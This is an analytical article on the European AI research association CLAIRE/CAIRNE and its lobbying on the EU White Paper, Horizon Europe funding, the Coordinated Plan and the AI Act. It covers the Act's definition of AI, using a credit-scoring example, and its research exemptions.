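# CLAIRE on European Union AI policy: the White Paper, the Coordinated Plan and the AI Act

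## What CLAIRE is and what the European Union was deciding

The Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, first known as CLAIRE and now as CAIRNE, is a non-profit association of AI research groups. Since 2018 it has urged the European Union to spend more on AI research, and it has commented on the EU's plans to regulate AI. Those plans became the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and sets rules for AI systems according to the risk they pose. CLAIRE commented in 2020, after the European Commission (the EU's executive, which drafts its laws) had published a White Paper on AI; in 2021, after the Commission had proposed the Act and a revised investment plan; and in 2023, while the EU's institutions were negotiating the final text.

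### An association of laboratories

Three academics started CLAIRE: Holger Hoos, a professor of machine learning at Leiden University; Morten Irgens, vice rector at Oslo Metropolitan University; and Philipp Slusallek, a scientific director at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. They launched it on 18 June 2018 with a vision document that about 600 researchers and other supporters had signed. CLAIRE's *About* page traces the initiative to April 2018, when 25 European countries signed a letter of intent to do more for AI research and the Commission published a first AI strategy. The founders also took inspiration from an earlier call for ELLIS, a European laboratory for machine learning.

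CLAIRE's motto was "Excellence across all of AI. For all of Europe. With a Human-Centred Focus." "All of AI" set it apart from ELLIS, because CLAIRE wanted support for automated reasoning, planning, optimisation and robotics as well as for machine learning. "All of Europe" meant a network of research centres across the continent, with a central hub that researchers would visit for limited periods. CLAIRE explained on its home page in 2020 that "human-centred" meant trustworthy AI that augments human intelligence and does not replace it. In 2019 CLAIRE and ELLIS tried and failed to write a joint bid for EU money. According to CLAIRE's *Updates*, the association's news log, one obstacle was that ELLIS did not want to make human-centred AI the focus. This is only one party's account. According to the same log, ELLIS later took up the theme.

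CLAIRE was not a legal entity for its first year and a half. It became an international non-profit association under Belgian law on 31 January 2020, partly because it was by then taking on official work for the Commission. When it answered the White Paper in June 2020, it had 375 member groups and institutes in 35 countries, up from 117 groups in December 2018. Its members together employed more than 21,000 people and spent over €400 million a year on AI research and supporting activities.

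Those numbers measure how much of European AI research belonged to the network. They are much weaker evidence of how many researchers agreed with any given CLAIRE position, since the 21,000 are the employees of member groups, including support staff. About 3,500 people had personally signed the vision document, 950 of them in industry. The association itself had only 15 support staff in seven offices. CLAIRE reported €1.58 million in sponsorship, in cash and in kind, from June 2018 to the end of 2020. Its sponsors were universities, research institutes, the European Space Agency and public bodies such as the Dutch interior ministry.

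CLAIRE later changed its name to CAIRNE, pronounced "kern". According to CAIRNE's home page, after five years of undisputed use the association learned that "CLAIRE" was a trademark, and it faced a legal challenge. It changed the name on its lawyers' advice but kept its full legal name and its mission. CLAIRE's *Press Releases* page runs to 11 April 2024 under the old name, so all its statements about the White Paper and the AI Act carry that name. The network has kept growing, and CAIRNE now counts over 500 groups with more than 27,000 employees in 39 countries.

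### Access to the Commission

Nine days after CLAIRE's launch, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of outside advisers, met for the first time. Six of its members were CLAIRE supporters, and the number later rose to ten. The group wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, published in April 2019, and policy and investment recommendations, published that June. The Commission held a formal public consultation on the guidelines but not on the recommendations. CLAIRE says it gave input on the recommendations through individual members of the group.

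On 15 November 2019 Hoos and Irgens briefed Margrethe Vestager, who was about to take charge of the Commission's digital policy. According to CLAIRE, she had asked for the meeting, and it was the association's first chance to present its vision at the top of the Commission. The following month CLAIRE announced an international advisory board that included Robert-Jan Smits, a former director-general for research at the Commission, and said he would advise it on working more closely with the Commission. On 18 February 2020, the day before the White Paper came out, the Commission's President, Ursula von der Leyen, visited CLAIRE's Brussels office and the AI centre that houses it.

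The visit on the eve of publication came too late to change the White Paper, but the earlier contacts might have influenced it. In March 2020 CLAIRE wrote that the White Paper's plan adopted "all key parts" of its own 2018 vision. Even if the two match that closely, it is hard to say who influenced whom, because the Commission's April 2018 strategy already called for stronger and better-connected research centres and helped prompt CLAIRE's founders to write their vision.

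CLAIRE's most durable channel to the Commission was Adra, the AI, Data and Robotics Association. In 2019 the Commission invited CLAIRE, ELLIS, the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI) and two industry-oriented bodies, the Big Data Value Association and euRobotics, to prepare a public-private partnership. The five founded Adra on 21 May 2021 to represent the non-government side of the partnership, and Irgens became its vice-president. A month later, the two sides agreed to invest €2.6 billion together by 2030, according to Adra's *European Commission and the AI, Data and Robotics Association sign partnership* (2021).

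Under the European Commission's *Memorandum of Understanding for the Co-programmed European Partnership* (2021), the Commission "envisages" up to €1.3 billion from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Adra's members envisage at least matching what the EU puts in, through contributions in kind. None of this is legally binding. The Commission also undertakes to take Adra's advice duly into account when it chooses the topics of its funding calls, which matters more to an association of laboratories than the money envisaged. Representatives of the member states still have to approve those topics, but Adra, and through it CLAIRE, has a regular place in discussions of what EU research money should fund.

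### An interest in the outcome

CLAIRE says on its About page that it "represents the interests of its members", and it lists taking part in EU funding calls among its activities. Its members are partly funded by the public research money that the association argues for. In December 2019 CLAIRE compared their joint budget, then put at over €300 million a year, with that of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which was roughly €1 billion a year. It wrote that the existing sum was less than a third of what Europe needed to stay at the forefront of AI.

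A funding decision in March 2020, while the consultation on the White Paper was under way, shows the interest at close range. The Commission had invited bids to form networks of AI research centres. The call text, which CORDIS's *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres* reproduces, foresaw up to four networks at about €12 million each and one coordinating project at about €2 million, €50 million in all. Five consortia won:

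| Consortium | Subject | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| TAILOR | Foundations of trustworthy AI | Fredrik Heintz, Linköping University; CLAIRE leadership team |
| HumanE-AI-Net | AI that enhances human intelligence | Paul Lukowicz, DFKI, a founding member of CLAIRE |
| AI4Media | AI for media and society | Yiannis Kompatsiaris, Centre for Research and Technology Hellas; CLAIRE member |
| VISION | Coordination of the four networks | Holger Hoos, Leiden University; chair of CLAIRE |
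| ELISE | Machine learning | Led from the ELLIS side |

Members of CLAIRE thus coordinated four of the five, as the association said in a press release, DFKI's *CLAIRE receives broad mandate and funding for shaping "AI made in Europe"*. ELISE received €12 million, according to Aalto University's *The European Commission offers significant support to Europe’s AI excellence*, leaving about €38 million for the others. That money did not go to CLAIRE as an organisation, and a coordinator keeps only a share of it. TAILOR alone brought together 54 research centres in 20 countries. CLAIRE members also took part in ELISE. VISION came closest to being a CLAIRE project, since it was "strongly building on the success and organisation of CLAIRE", according to its official description on CORDIS.

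The same people held several roles. Heintz had just won the TAILOR grant when he and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology led the task force that wrote CLAIRE's response to the White Paper. Heintz was also a member of the Commission's expert group, as Linköping University (2020) noted when it announced the grant. The institutions published all of this themselves, and such overlap is to be expected when a funder wants expert advice and most of the experts need funding, but it means the Commission was hearing from its own grantees.

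A hostile opinion piece on the website illuminem calls CLAIRE and euRobotics "industry support-and-lobbying organizations". "Lobbying" is fair, but "industry" fits CLAIRE badly because its core members are research groups, although it was also trying to build a parallel network of companies. Those members would receive part of any increase in AI research funding, so CLAIRE's claim that Europe spends too little on AI research needs support from other sources. Its members had less to gain directly from the wording of the AI Act, though they did have something to lose if the law applied to their research.

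### From White Paper to law

EU policy on AI ran along two tracks, spending and regulation, and the institutions decide the two in different ways.

The spending track began with the Coordinated Plan, which the Commission and the member states first issued in December 2018, with Norway and Switzerland taking part. It proposed joint action on investment, data, talent and trust, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Member States and Commission to work together to boost artificial intelligence*. The plan does not commit anyone to spending. National governments decide what they spend, and the EU's contribution depends on programmes such as Horizon Europe, whose size the member states and the European Parliament settle in the EU's long-term budget.

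The White Paper of February 2020 covered both tracks. It proposed ways to raise investment, including a single "lighthouse centre" for European AI research, and set out options for regulating risky uses of AI. A white paper is a statement of intentions on which the Commission invites comment, and it has no legal force. The regulatory track then followed the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, in which only the Commission can propose a law. The Parliament, elected by citizens, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, each agree on their own amendments. Negotiators for the three institutions then work out a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, and both the Parliament and the Council must approve it.

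| Date | EU decision | CLAIRE's intervention |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | First Coordinated Plan | |
| 19 February 2020 | White Paper; public consultation opens | |
| June 2020 | Consultation closes | Response with ten recommendations |
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act and revises the Coordinated Plan | Feedback on both, August 2021 |
| 6 December 2022 | Council agrees its position | |
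| 14 June 2023 | Parliament agrees its position; trilogue begins | Statement on "AI made in Europe", 30 June 2023 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach political agreement | |
| March and May 2024 | Parliament, then Council, approve the text | |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force; its duties start to apply in stages | |

The resulting Act sorts AI systems into tiers by the harm their use could do. The top tier is a short list of banned practices, such as social scoring and manipulation that causes people serious harm. The second tier is high-risk systems, which a provider may put on the market only after meeting requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. A system can be high-risk because it belongs to a product whose safety EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because it is used for a sensitive purpose listed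 in the Act, such as screening job applicants, grading students, assessing creditworthiness or policing. The third tier requires disclosure, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. Most other software, such as spam filters, faces no new requirements. During the negotiations, legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind today's chatbots. The Act also has a research exemption. *Artificial intelligence*, a page for scientists from France's national research organisation, CNRS, explains that laboratories can test AI more freely as long as they do not place it on the market.

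### What a consultation response can do

Anyone may answer a Commission consultation. The Commission reads the submissions and publishes a summary, but it need not follow any of them or explain to each respondent why it did not. A response can give officials an argument, a piece of evidence or a usable definition before they settle their text.

When CLAIRE answered the White Paper in June 2020, no draft law existed, and the basic design was still open. By August 2021 the Commission had published its proposal, and the power to amend it had passed to the Parliament and the Council. Feedback at that stage helps mainly if a member of the Parliament or a national government turns it into an amendment. The statement of June 2023 was a public appeal made outside any consultation, when a few negotiators were bargaining from starting positions that the Parliament and the Council had already fixed.

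A clause in the final Act is difficult to trace to one respondent. Companies, universities, civil society groups and governments often asked for the same thing, and sometimes the Commission had already planned to do it. A match between CLAIRE's request and the law is weak evidence of influence unless a document connects the two.

A consultation response has even less influence on spending, because the Commission does not control the amounts. So in September 2020, when cuts to the planned research budget were under discussion, CLAIRE joined ELLIS and EurAI in an open letter opposing them. According to CLAIRE, the three associations addressed the letter to the members of the European Parliament and the European Council, and called on the national governments to support Horizon Europe's full budget.

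## The 2020 response to the White Paper

CLAIRE reacted to the White Paper on 20 February 2020, the day after the Commission published it. In DFKI's press release *CLAIRE, the world’s largest network for artificial intelligence research, welcomes new EU plan*, the association claimed that the plan adopted "all key parts" of CLAIRE's 2018 vision, a claim it repeated in March. Jeroen van den Hoven, one of CLAIRE's experts on AI ethics, agreed with the Commission's intention to regulate AI according to risk. Morten Irgens was less satisfied and wanted more short-term action to keep Europe competitive.

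### How much of the vision the Commission adopted

In outline, the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* matches what Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek had proposed in *A European Vision for AI*. Both include networks of centres, a lighthouse centre to coordinate them and a "human-centric" approach. The Commission also wanted to combine machine learning with symbolic methods, in which people write down rules and facts for software to reason with. In this it agreed with CLAIRE, which opposed a strategy of machine learning alone.

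The two proposals match much less closely on funding and facilities. The hub proposed by CLAIRE's founders was to have a large data and computer centre, robotics laboratories and test facilities. In a leaflet about the plan, CLAIRE described the computing as "Google-scale" and expected total funding in the same range as CERN's for at least ten years. The Commission gave its lighthouse centre no budget, site or computers. It had proposed more than €4 billion for computing, data and cloud infrastructure under the EU's Digital Europe programme, but did not tie that money to the centre. The "dedicated amount" it mentioned for centres was for testing sites, where developers try out AI before deployment.

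The founders had also wanted a substantial part of research funding to follow a scientist's track record, with little paperwork. They had called for an "AI manifesto", modelled on the physicists' Russell-Einstein manifesto of 1955, to set limits on responsible use and anticipate the effects of human-level AI. The Commission took up neither idea in the White Paper. CLAIRE's claim is therefore fair about the plan's structure but wrong about its scale, as its June response suggests. In that response, CLAIRE asked again for computing infrastructure and for funding by track record.

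### The ten recommendations

CLAIRE reported that the task force led by Fredrik Heintz and van den Hoven wrote the response with input from CLAIRE's advisory board and members. The response centred on ten recommendations. AIhub's *CLAIRE endorses EU plan for AI and makes 10 key recommendations* (2020) reproduced all ten, with a comment from Holger Hoos that the White Paper was "a compelling blueprint" but still lacked important details.

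Three of the response's ten points concern research funding. CLAIRE wanted regulation to be accompanied by swift and substantial investment, including in curiosity-driven foundational research. It asked for simpler ways of distributing the money, favouring people and institutions with a record of excellence in AI or demonstrated potential for it. It also wanted publicly funded projects, in areas that matter to society, that were large enough to compete with the big American and Chinese companies.

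In the 2018 vision, Hoos and colleagues gave an example of what simpler allocation might look like. Germany's Reinhart Koselleck programme gives excellent researchers up to €1.25 million based on a five-page proposal. This saves time for applicants and reviewers, but it also favours established researchers, many of whom belonged to CLAIRE. Adding "demonstrated potential" as a criterion reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to decide which newcomers have shown enough potential.

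On business, CLAIRE asked for a strategy for AI innovation across Europe, policy instruments that take account of entrepreneurs and private capital, and measures to increase AI uptake in the industries that drive the European economy. The White Paper already promised support of this kind: a €100 million pilot fund for investing in innovative AI companies, a public-private partnership, and at least one innovation hub specialising in AI in every member state. CLAIRE also wanted money to improve public understanding of AI, so that people would have realistic expectations and an adequate sense of the risks.

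CLAIRE made two recommendations on ethics. One was to build on earlier EU work on responsible research. The other was to extend "privacy by design" and "safety by design", the practice of building protections into a product from the start, to "ethics by design". AIhub lists the means CLAIRE proposed: standards, metrics, legislation, and institutions for auditing, monitoring, inspection and certification. CLAIRE was thus asking for binding rules and inspectors to enforce them, which is more than one might expect from an association of laboratories. The metrics are the hard part, because an inspector can certify that a credit model is fair only after somebody has decided which measure of fairness to use and what score is good enough.

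### Leading in regulation and leading in AI

CLAIRE justified its call for research money with an argument about leadership. It stated the first two of these premises and needs the other two for the conclusion to follow:

1. Europe cannot lead in regulating AI without leading in AI.
2. Europe cannot lead in AI applications or innovation without leading in foundational AI research.
3. Leading in AI includes leading in applications or innovation.
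4. Europe will not lead in foundational research without swift and substantial new investment.

If all four are true, a Europe that wants to lead in regulation has to pay for foundational research.

The White Paper gives some support to the need for new investment. It cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that Europe invested some €3.2 billion in AI in 2016, compared with around €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia. However, these totals cover far more than foundational research, and CLAIRE's founders had written that many leading figures in the field were European, though they worried that these people were leaving.

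Research and applications are less closely linked than CLAIRE suggested. According to a 2019 survey that the Commission also cited, over half of Europe's top manufacturers used AI somewhere in their operations, compared with 30% in Japan and 28% in the United States. Europe led in this use of AI even though it was behind in investment. Its good research may have helped, but its large manufacturing industry presumably did too, and companies can apply methods that scientists elsewhere have published.

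The opening premise is the most open to attack. A regulator's power comes largely from the size of its market. A company that wants to sell in the EU has to follow EU rules wherever it does its research, and it may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. Legal scholars call this the "Brussels effect". If it works for AI, Europe can lead in regulation while importing most of its AI. The Commission could already point to some influence. The EU was closely involved in drafting the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the G20 endorsed them in June 2019.

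But those principles are voluntary, and governments sign up to voluntary principles more readily than they copy binding law. In *What's in a Name?*, Renda and Engler (2023) wanted the AI Act to set a global example but doubted that the Brussels effect would occur.

CLAIRE would do better to start from a more modest premise, that regulators need people who can write technical standards, test systems and check what companies tell them. A region with little AI research of its own would have to borrow those people from the companies it regulates. That is a good reason to fund research, though it does not require Europe to lead the world. Regulation may also help the industry. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) argued in its own response to the Commission, *Consultation on the European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, that trustworthy technology contributes to long-term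 competitiveness, because accidents and misuse would undermine trust. CLAIRE could accept this, since it wanted investment alongside regulation and did not ask the Commission to delay regulation.

### What counts as AI

CLAIRE's third recommendation was to define AI by what separates it from other advanced computing, namely that AI approaches "exhibit key aspects of behaviour considered as intelligent in humans". It warned that an unusual definition could cause both funding and regulation to miss what people commonly understand as AI. CLAIRE was probably objecting to a passage in the White Paper that names "data" and "algorithms" as the main elements of AI, a description that fits almost any software. In 2018 the Commission had used a definition that was much closer to CLAIRE's and began with systems that "display intelligent behaviour".

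A credit scorer shows how much depends on the wording. Suppose that a bank has records of past borrowers and knows who failed to repay. It fits a logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each fact about a borrower a weight, adds up the weighted facts to a score $z$, and converts the score into a probability of default:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fitted score is $z = -2 + 0.8m$, where $m$ is the number of missed payments. The estimated chance of default is 12% for an applicant with no missed payments and 40% for one with two. The bank refuses anyone above 30%. A real scorer would use more facts but work the same way.

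Whether the scorer counts as AI under CLAIRE's criterion depends on what "behaviour" means. If it means the task, the scorer is AI, because a bank clerk needs intelligence to judge whether a stranger will repay a loan. But then a pocket calculator might be AI too, since people also need intelligence to do long division. If it means the method, the scorer looks like plain arithmetic and does not count. CLAIRE's criterion captures how people talk about AI, but it would give a bank's lawyer little help in classifying the scorer.

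The scorer meets the White Paper's description because it consists of data and an algorithm, but that alone would not have made it subject to the new requirements. The Commission proposed to apply them, in general, only where both the sector and the use were risky. Its examples of risky sectors were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector. They did not include finance, although the Commission left room to add sectors and certain uses affecting consumers.

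In the 2021 proposal, the Commission defined AI by a list of techniques in Annex I. Minimize Regret's *Everything is an AI Technique* (2021), a blog post, reprints the list: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches; and "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". Logistic regression falls under both machine learning and statistics. The blogger was pleased that the list covered everything, but DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a digital industry trade association, complained that counting such "basic" algorithms as AI would dramatically increase the scope of the law.

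The member states then pressed for a narrower text, and the final Act's definition has no list of techniques. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that enable inference. It does not list statistics separately, so the scorer now has to qualify as machine learning. On the plain wording it does, because the bank's software learned the weights from past loans.

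The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) make this less certain. They count software that learns from labelled examples, such as a fraud detector, as AI, and the scorer learns from loans labelled "repaid" or "not repaid". But they exclude systems that improve or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission reasons that such systems can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing", and that many years of established use may be a sign of this. Statisticians have used logistic regression for decades. The Commission also excludes systems whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" can achieve, though its examples, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, are simpler than the scorer.

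The Irish Council for Civil Liberties disputed any reading that would exempt the scorer from the Act. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), written in February about the first published version of the guidelines, it argued that the exclusion covers only tools that make a computation run better, so a logistic regression that decides about people remains subject to the Act. It also called the test of long use "bizarre", but the Commission kept that test in the version dated July 2025.

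ICCL's reading fits the Act better. The Act lists assessing creditworthiness as a high-risk use, and that listing would achieve little if it excluded regression, a standard method for the task. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Until it does, a bank can argue that its regression model is ordinary software, an argument not open to a competitor that uses a neural network.

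That difference between two banks making the same decision is the best reason for a broad definition. *EU policy makers*, a joint statement by AlgorithmWatch and the digital-rights group Access Now, argued that a system's effect on people should count, whatever technology causes it, and gave creditworthiness scoring as an example. Renda and Engler added that a regression is as opaque as a neural network to a refused applicant who gets no explanation. They also warned that developers could evade a narrow definition by translating a machine-learning model into step-by-step code.

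A system does not acquire duties just by counting as AI, which weakens the usual objection that a broad definition over-regulates. Renda and Engler cited the European Commission's estimate that less than 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, and the Commission still expects the vast majority to face no requirements under the Act. They conceded that a badly drawn high-risk category could include trivial software, and proposed that an EU AI office work with sector regulators to determine which techniques are risky in which settings.

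CLAIRE's concern is more persuasive for funding than for regulation. If every statistical method counts as AI, almost any data project can apply for AI research money. But CLAIRE wanted one definition for both purposes. Grants can reasonably depend on whether a project advances the science of AI, but a law that protects borrowers should not depend on how sophisticated the software is. The final Act separates AI from simpler software, as CLAIRE wanted, but it uses inference as the test and makes no comparison with human intelligence.

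### The lighthouse centre

CLAIRE devoted its last recommendation to the lighthouse centre, which it hoped would resemble the hub in its 2018 vision. It wanted the centre to have large-scale data and computing facilities and to unite European AI research "without permanently dislocating talent from where it is needed most". It also wanted the site chosen by politically neutral criteria, validated by outsiders, which was sensible because member states compete to host EU institutions.

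Hoos had already raised the worry about talent in 2018, when he told I/O Magazine that CLAIRE did not want to found an elite institute that "draws all the good people away". Its hub was therefore to have only visiting researchers, who would take what they had learned back to their own laboratories. The Commission wanted its centre to "attract investments and the best talents in the field", and did not specify whether these people would stay. A centre that recruits the best people permanently would gain its reputation partly by weakening the universities they left.

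The comparison with CERN supports only part of this design. Particle physicists share CERN because their experiments need an accelerator that no single laboratory could afford. AI researchers also need expensive machines, and van Harmelen, speaking for CLAIRE's plan in the same magazine, said it made no sense to build the same infrastructure in several countries. But AI researchers can use computers remotely, and Hoos and colleagues accepted that AI depends less than physics on a single experimental facility. The case for one building therefore rests on robotics laboratories, test sites and working face to face, whose value is harder to measure. Three years after the White Paper, CLAIRE (2023) still presented a large, publicly funded research centre as a key element of its vision.

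### The budget fight of late 2020

CLAIRE was asking for more research money at a time when national governments planned to cut the Commission's proposed budget for Horizon Europe. After a summit in July 2020, they intended to provide €80.9 billion for 2021 to 2027 instead of €94.4 billion, according to Research Professional News' *Groups representing early career researchers urge governments to reverse planned budget cuts*. Nineteen academies of young researchers protested on 14 September, and CLAIRE, ELLIS and EurAI published their joint letter ten days later. In its summary of the letter, CLAIRE called AI a source of general-purpose technologies that drive growth. It asked the EU to strengthen funding schemes that already worked, above all the European Research Council (ERC), which funds research that scientists propose themselves.

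They got part of what they wanted. On 10 November negotiators restored €4 billion, about 30% of the cut. Times Higher Education reported that the final deal of 11 December came to €84.9 billion in 2018 prices, or €95.5 billion in current prices. The ERC gained €1.1 billion, bringing its budget to just above €16 billion, according to Science|Business' *EU announces budget breakdown for Horizon Europe after 14-hour talks*. Its governing body, the ERC Scientific Council (2020), had said the ERC needed at least €16.6 billion to have some hope of avoiding stagnation.

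The Council credited the European Parliament's negotiators with the November increase, and described a campaign that included university associations, six large national research organisations and young scientists. Three AI associations were a small part of that campaign. The same dispute has since resumed. Times Higher Education's *EU would ‘regret’ Horizon Europe budget cuts ‘for years’* (2026) reports a plan by the Council's Cypriot presidency to cut €7 billion from the proposed budget for the next research programme.

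CLAIRE had already urged its members to answer a Commission survey on funding priorities for AI. On 18 December 2020, a week after the deal, it sent the Commission six more recommendations on the subject. Because the total was already agreed, the recommendations could affect only how the EU divided the money. The Commission had promised in the White Paper to revise the Coordinated Plan by the end of 2020, but did so in April 2021, together with its proposal for the AI Act. CLAIRE judged that the two together failed to balance regulation and innovation.

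## The 2021 feedback on the proposed AI Act and the Coordinated Plan

CLAIRE announced on 9 August 2021 that it had sent the Commission feedback on both documents. The consultation on the proposed Act had closed three days earlier with 304 submissions, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. CLAIRE's submission identified 5 major issues and 12 specific concerns, and made 14 recommendations. The full document was not available to consult, and CLAIRE's published summary does not list these points.

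In the summary, CLAIRE backed the Commission's aim of protecting citizens' rights while making investment and innovation easier. It thought the Act was well intended, but expected it to miss its "intended upsides" and create "downsides of serious concern". It considered the Coordinated Plan's goals worthwhile and achievable, but judged the funding and the "array of mechanisms" insufficient for European leadership in key areas of AI. It also saw major risks of Europe falling further behind.

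A year earlier, as AIhub reported, CLAIRE had found the White Paper "closely aligned" with its own vision. Its tone had since changed a good deal, though its position may have changed less. It had already wanted investment to accompany regulation, and by August 2021 it was responding to a detailed draft law that came with, in its view, too little money. Its complaint that "the sum of the initiatives" lacked balance fits that reading. But CLAIRE also criticised the Act itself, so more money would not have met all of its objections.

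### What the Coordinated Plan offered

The European Commission issued the revised plan as an annex to its *Fostering a European approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The plan had four aims: to provide the data and computing that AI needs, to support research and bring it to market, to make sure AI serves people, and to build European leadership in particular fields, including health, robotics, farming, policing and migration.

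The European Commission planned to invest €1 billion a year in AI through Horizon Europe and Digital Europe. It hoped that companies and national governments would raise the total to €20 billion a year over the decade. Governments also had to spend at least a fifth of the money they received from the EU's pandemic recovery fund on digital projects. That came to as much as €134 billion, but it was not only for AI.

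Only the €1 billion a year was EU programme money meant for AI. CLAIRE's founders had wanted about that much, a budget like CERN's, for their network and hub alone. The Commission's €1 billion also had to pay for testing sites and for helping businesses adopt AI, so the plan was bound to look small by CLAIRE's standard. The €20 billion was a goal that depended on spending by others, and the Commission had already set it in the White Paper.

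The recovery fund was far larger, but national governments chose the projects and had only a few years to spend the money. Those terms suit new equipment or digital public services better than a research centre meant to run for decades. CLAIRE may have had this mismatch in mind when it criticised the plan's mechanisms, but in its summary it does not explain what it meant by "mechanisms" or say how much money would have been enough.

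In Axel Voss' *Position Paper on the 2021 'Coordinated Plan on AI'* (2022), the German member of the European Parliament wrote that the EU was steadily losing competitiveness, partly because of high regulatory burdens. He also wrote that it had lost one of its leading AI countries through Brexit, with 1,000 AI companies in London alone. His paper shows that CLAIRE's concern was shared in the Parliament, which could amend the Act. It is weaker evidence that more EU money would have closed the gap, since companies may choose London for its investors or its labour market.

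### Critics who wanted a stronger law

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, criticised the proposal on different grounds. In its response of 3 August, EDRi (2021) welcomed the attempt to regulate AI but doubted that the Act would do enough for fundamental rights. It was especially concerned about AI systems that "systematically target, harm and exclude marginalised communities".

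The rules on facial recognition show what EDRi meant. The Commission proposed to ban the police from identifying people live in public places by their faces or other bodily features, with exceptions such as searching for a missing child or preventing a terrorist attack. Chander (2021), writing for EDRi, argued that these exceptions left "ample room" for surveillance. The police have to install cameras beforehand to use them in an emergency, so the equipment for wider monitoring would already be in place.

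CLAIRE's verdict and EDRi's are partly compatible. A law that fails to protect people from surveillance does not deliver one of its intended benefits, and many in CLAIRE's own community doubted that the Act would provide this protection. Science|Business reported a CLAIRE survey in which about three quarters of respondents agreed with regulating AI according to risk. They were split over whether the Act would make AI transparent or protect citizens from mass surveillance, social scoring and manipulation. However, the respondents answered as individuals, and CLAIRE's summary does not mention surveillance.

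Researchers also had practical objections. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI criticised the requirement that training data be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". He told Science|Business that this was "just not how this works", because data never represent reality perfectly. Andrea Renda, who had sat on the Commission's expert group, feared that a supervisory board of national representatives would leave little room for scientists.

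Legislators later dealt with both objections. The final Act requires data for high-risk systems to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", and it sets up a scientific panel of independent experts. CLAIRE is not on record as raising either objection. Holger Hoos, speaking for himself in the same article, praised EU policymaking for including "more voices, and more perspectives" than the American or Chinese process.

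BDVA/DAIRO, one of CLAIRE's partners in Adra, warned in *Towards a European AI regulation* that the new rules could burden small companies and research and education organisations. The effect on CLAIRE's members depended largely on whether the Act would apply to research.

### How research came to be exempt

CLAIRE did not mention a research exemption in its August 2021 feedback summary or ask for one in its ten recommendations of 2020. Its full feedback may have covered the subject, but the published summary does not show that CLAIRE either sought or opposed an exemption.

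The Guild of European Research-Intensive Universities, an association of 21 universities, published its requests on the AI Act in December 2021. It accepted that the Commission did not intend to regulate research, but the proposal contained no general exemption for research. The closest it came was Recital 16, a passage in the preamble about systems designed to distort people's behaviour. Legitimate research on such systems would remain possible if it exposed nobody to harm through actual use and followed recognised ethical standards.

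The Guild's *Proposals for the Artificial Intelligence Act* asked the legislators to extend this protection to research on the other prohibited systems and to move it from a recital into the articles. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no rights of its own. The Guild also feared extra paperwork. Applicants for EU grants already had to describe the ethical risks of any AI they planned to develop or use, and the Guild did not want every applicant to have to prove compliance with the Act as well. It suggested requiring ethical approval only for projects involving specific risky systems.

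The Council and the Parliament each added an exemption, and the final text combines the two.

| Text | Treatment of research |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No exemption in the articles; a recital protects some research on manipulative systems |
| Council position, December 2022 | Exempts systems made and used solely for scientific research, and all research and development activity on AI systems |
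| Parliament position, June 2023 | Exempts research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions |
| Final Act, 2024 | Article 2(6) exempts systems and models made and used solely for scientific research; Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions |

Article 2(6) comes from the Council and Article 2(8) mostly from the Parliament. The Council's exemption for research activity did not end at release, so universities would have had more freedom under its version. A late draft, which Algolia's *Article 2* reproduces, already has both provisions and covers models as well as complete systems. The Guild got a general exemption in the articles, as it had wanted, but it was one of several critics who had pointed out the gap, so the result is little evidence of its own influence.

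Article 2(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, exempts an AI system or model only if its developers made it and put it into service specifically "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The preamble, reprinted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that any other AI system scientists use in their research remains subject to the Act. For example, the Act still covers a commercial chatbot when a laboratory uses it to sort data.

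### One model, from training to a trial with patients

A university group might train a neural network to find blood clots in the lungs on hospital scans. Such software is normally a medical device, and it counts as high-risk under the Act if an outside body has to check it before sale.

Article 2(8) exempts the work while the group trains the network and tests it on stored scans. The exemption applies even if the group hopes to sell the result one day, because product-oriented research is also exempt before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25*. Other laws still apply, including personal data law.

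The group then publishes a paper and uploads the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that others can check and reuse them. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that this ordinary step can end the exemption. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Article 2(8) stops applying once somebody places a system or model on the market.
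2. Placing it on the market means supplying it for the first time in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays.
3. "Commercial" should have a broad meaning that includes professional work at a university.
4. Article 2(6) covers putting a system into service for research, and does not mention publishing it.
5. So a researcher who uploads a regulated system or model can acquire the duties of a provider.

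The whole argument depends on the third step. Wernick and Meding support this step by pointing out that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as product safety, and that its definition of a provider includes public bodies. Many high-risk uses are in government, and a narrow reading of "commercial" might leave out the public bodies that build such systems.

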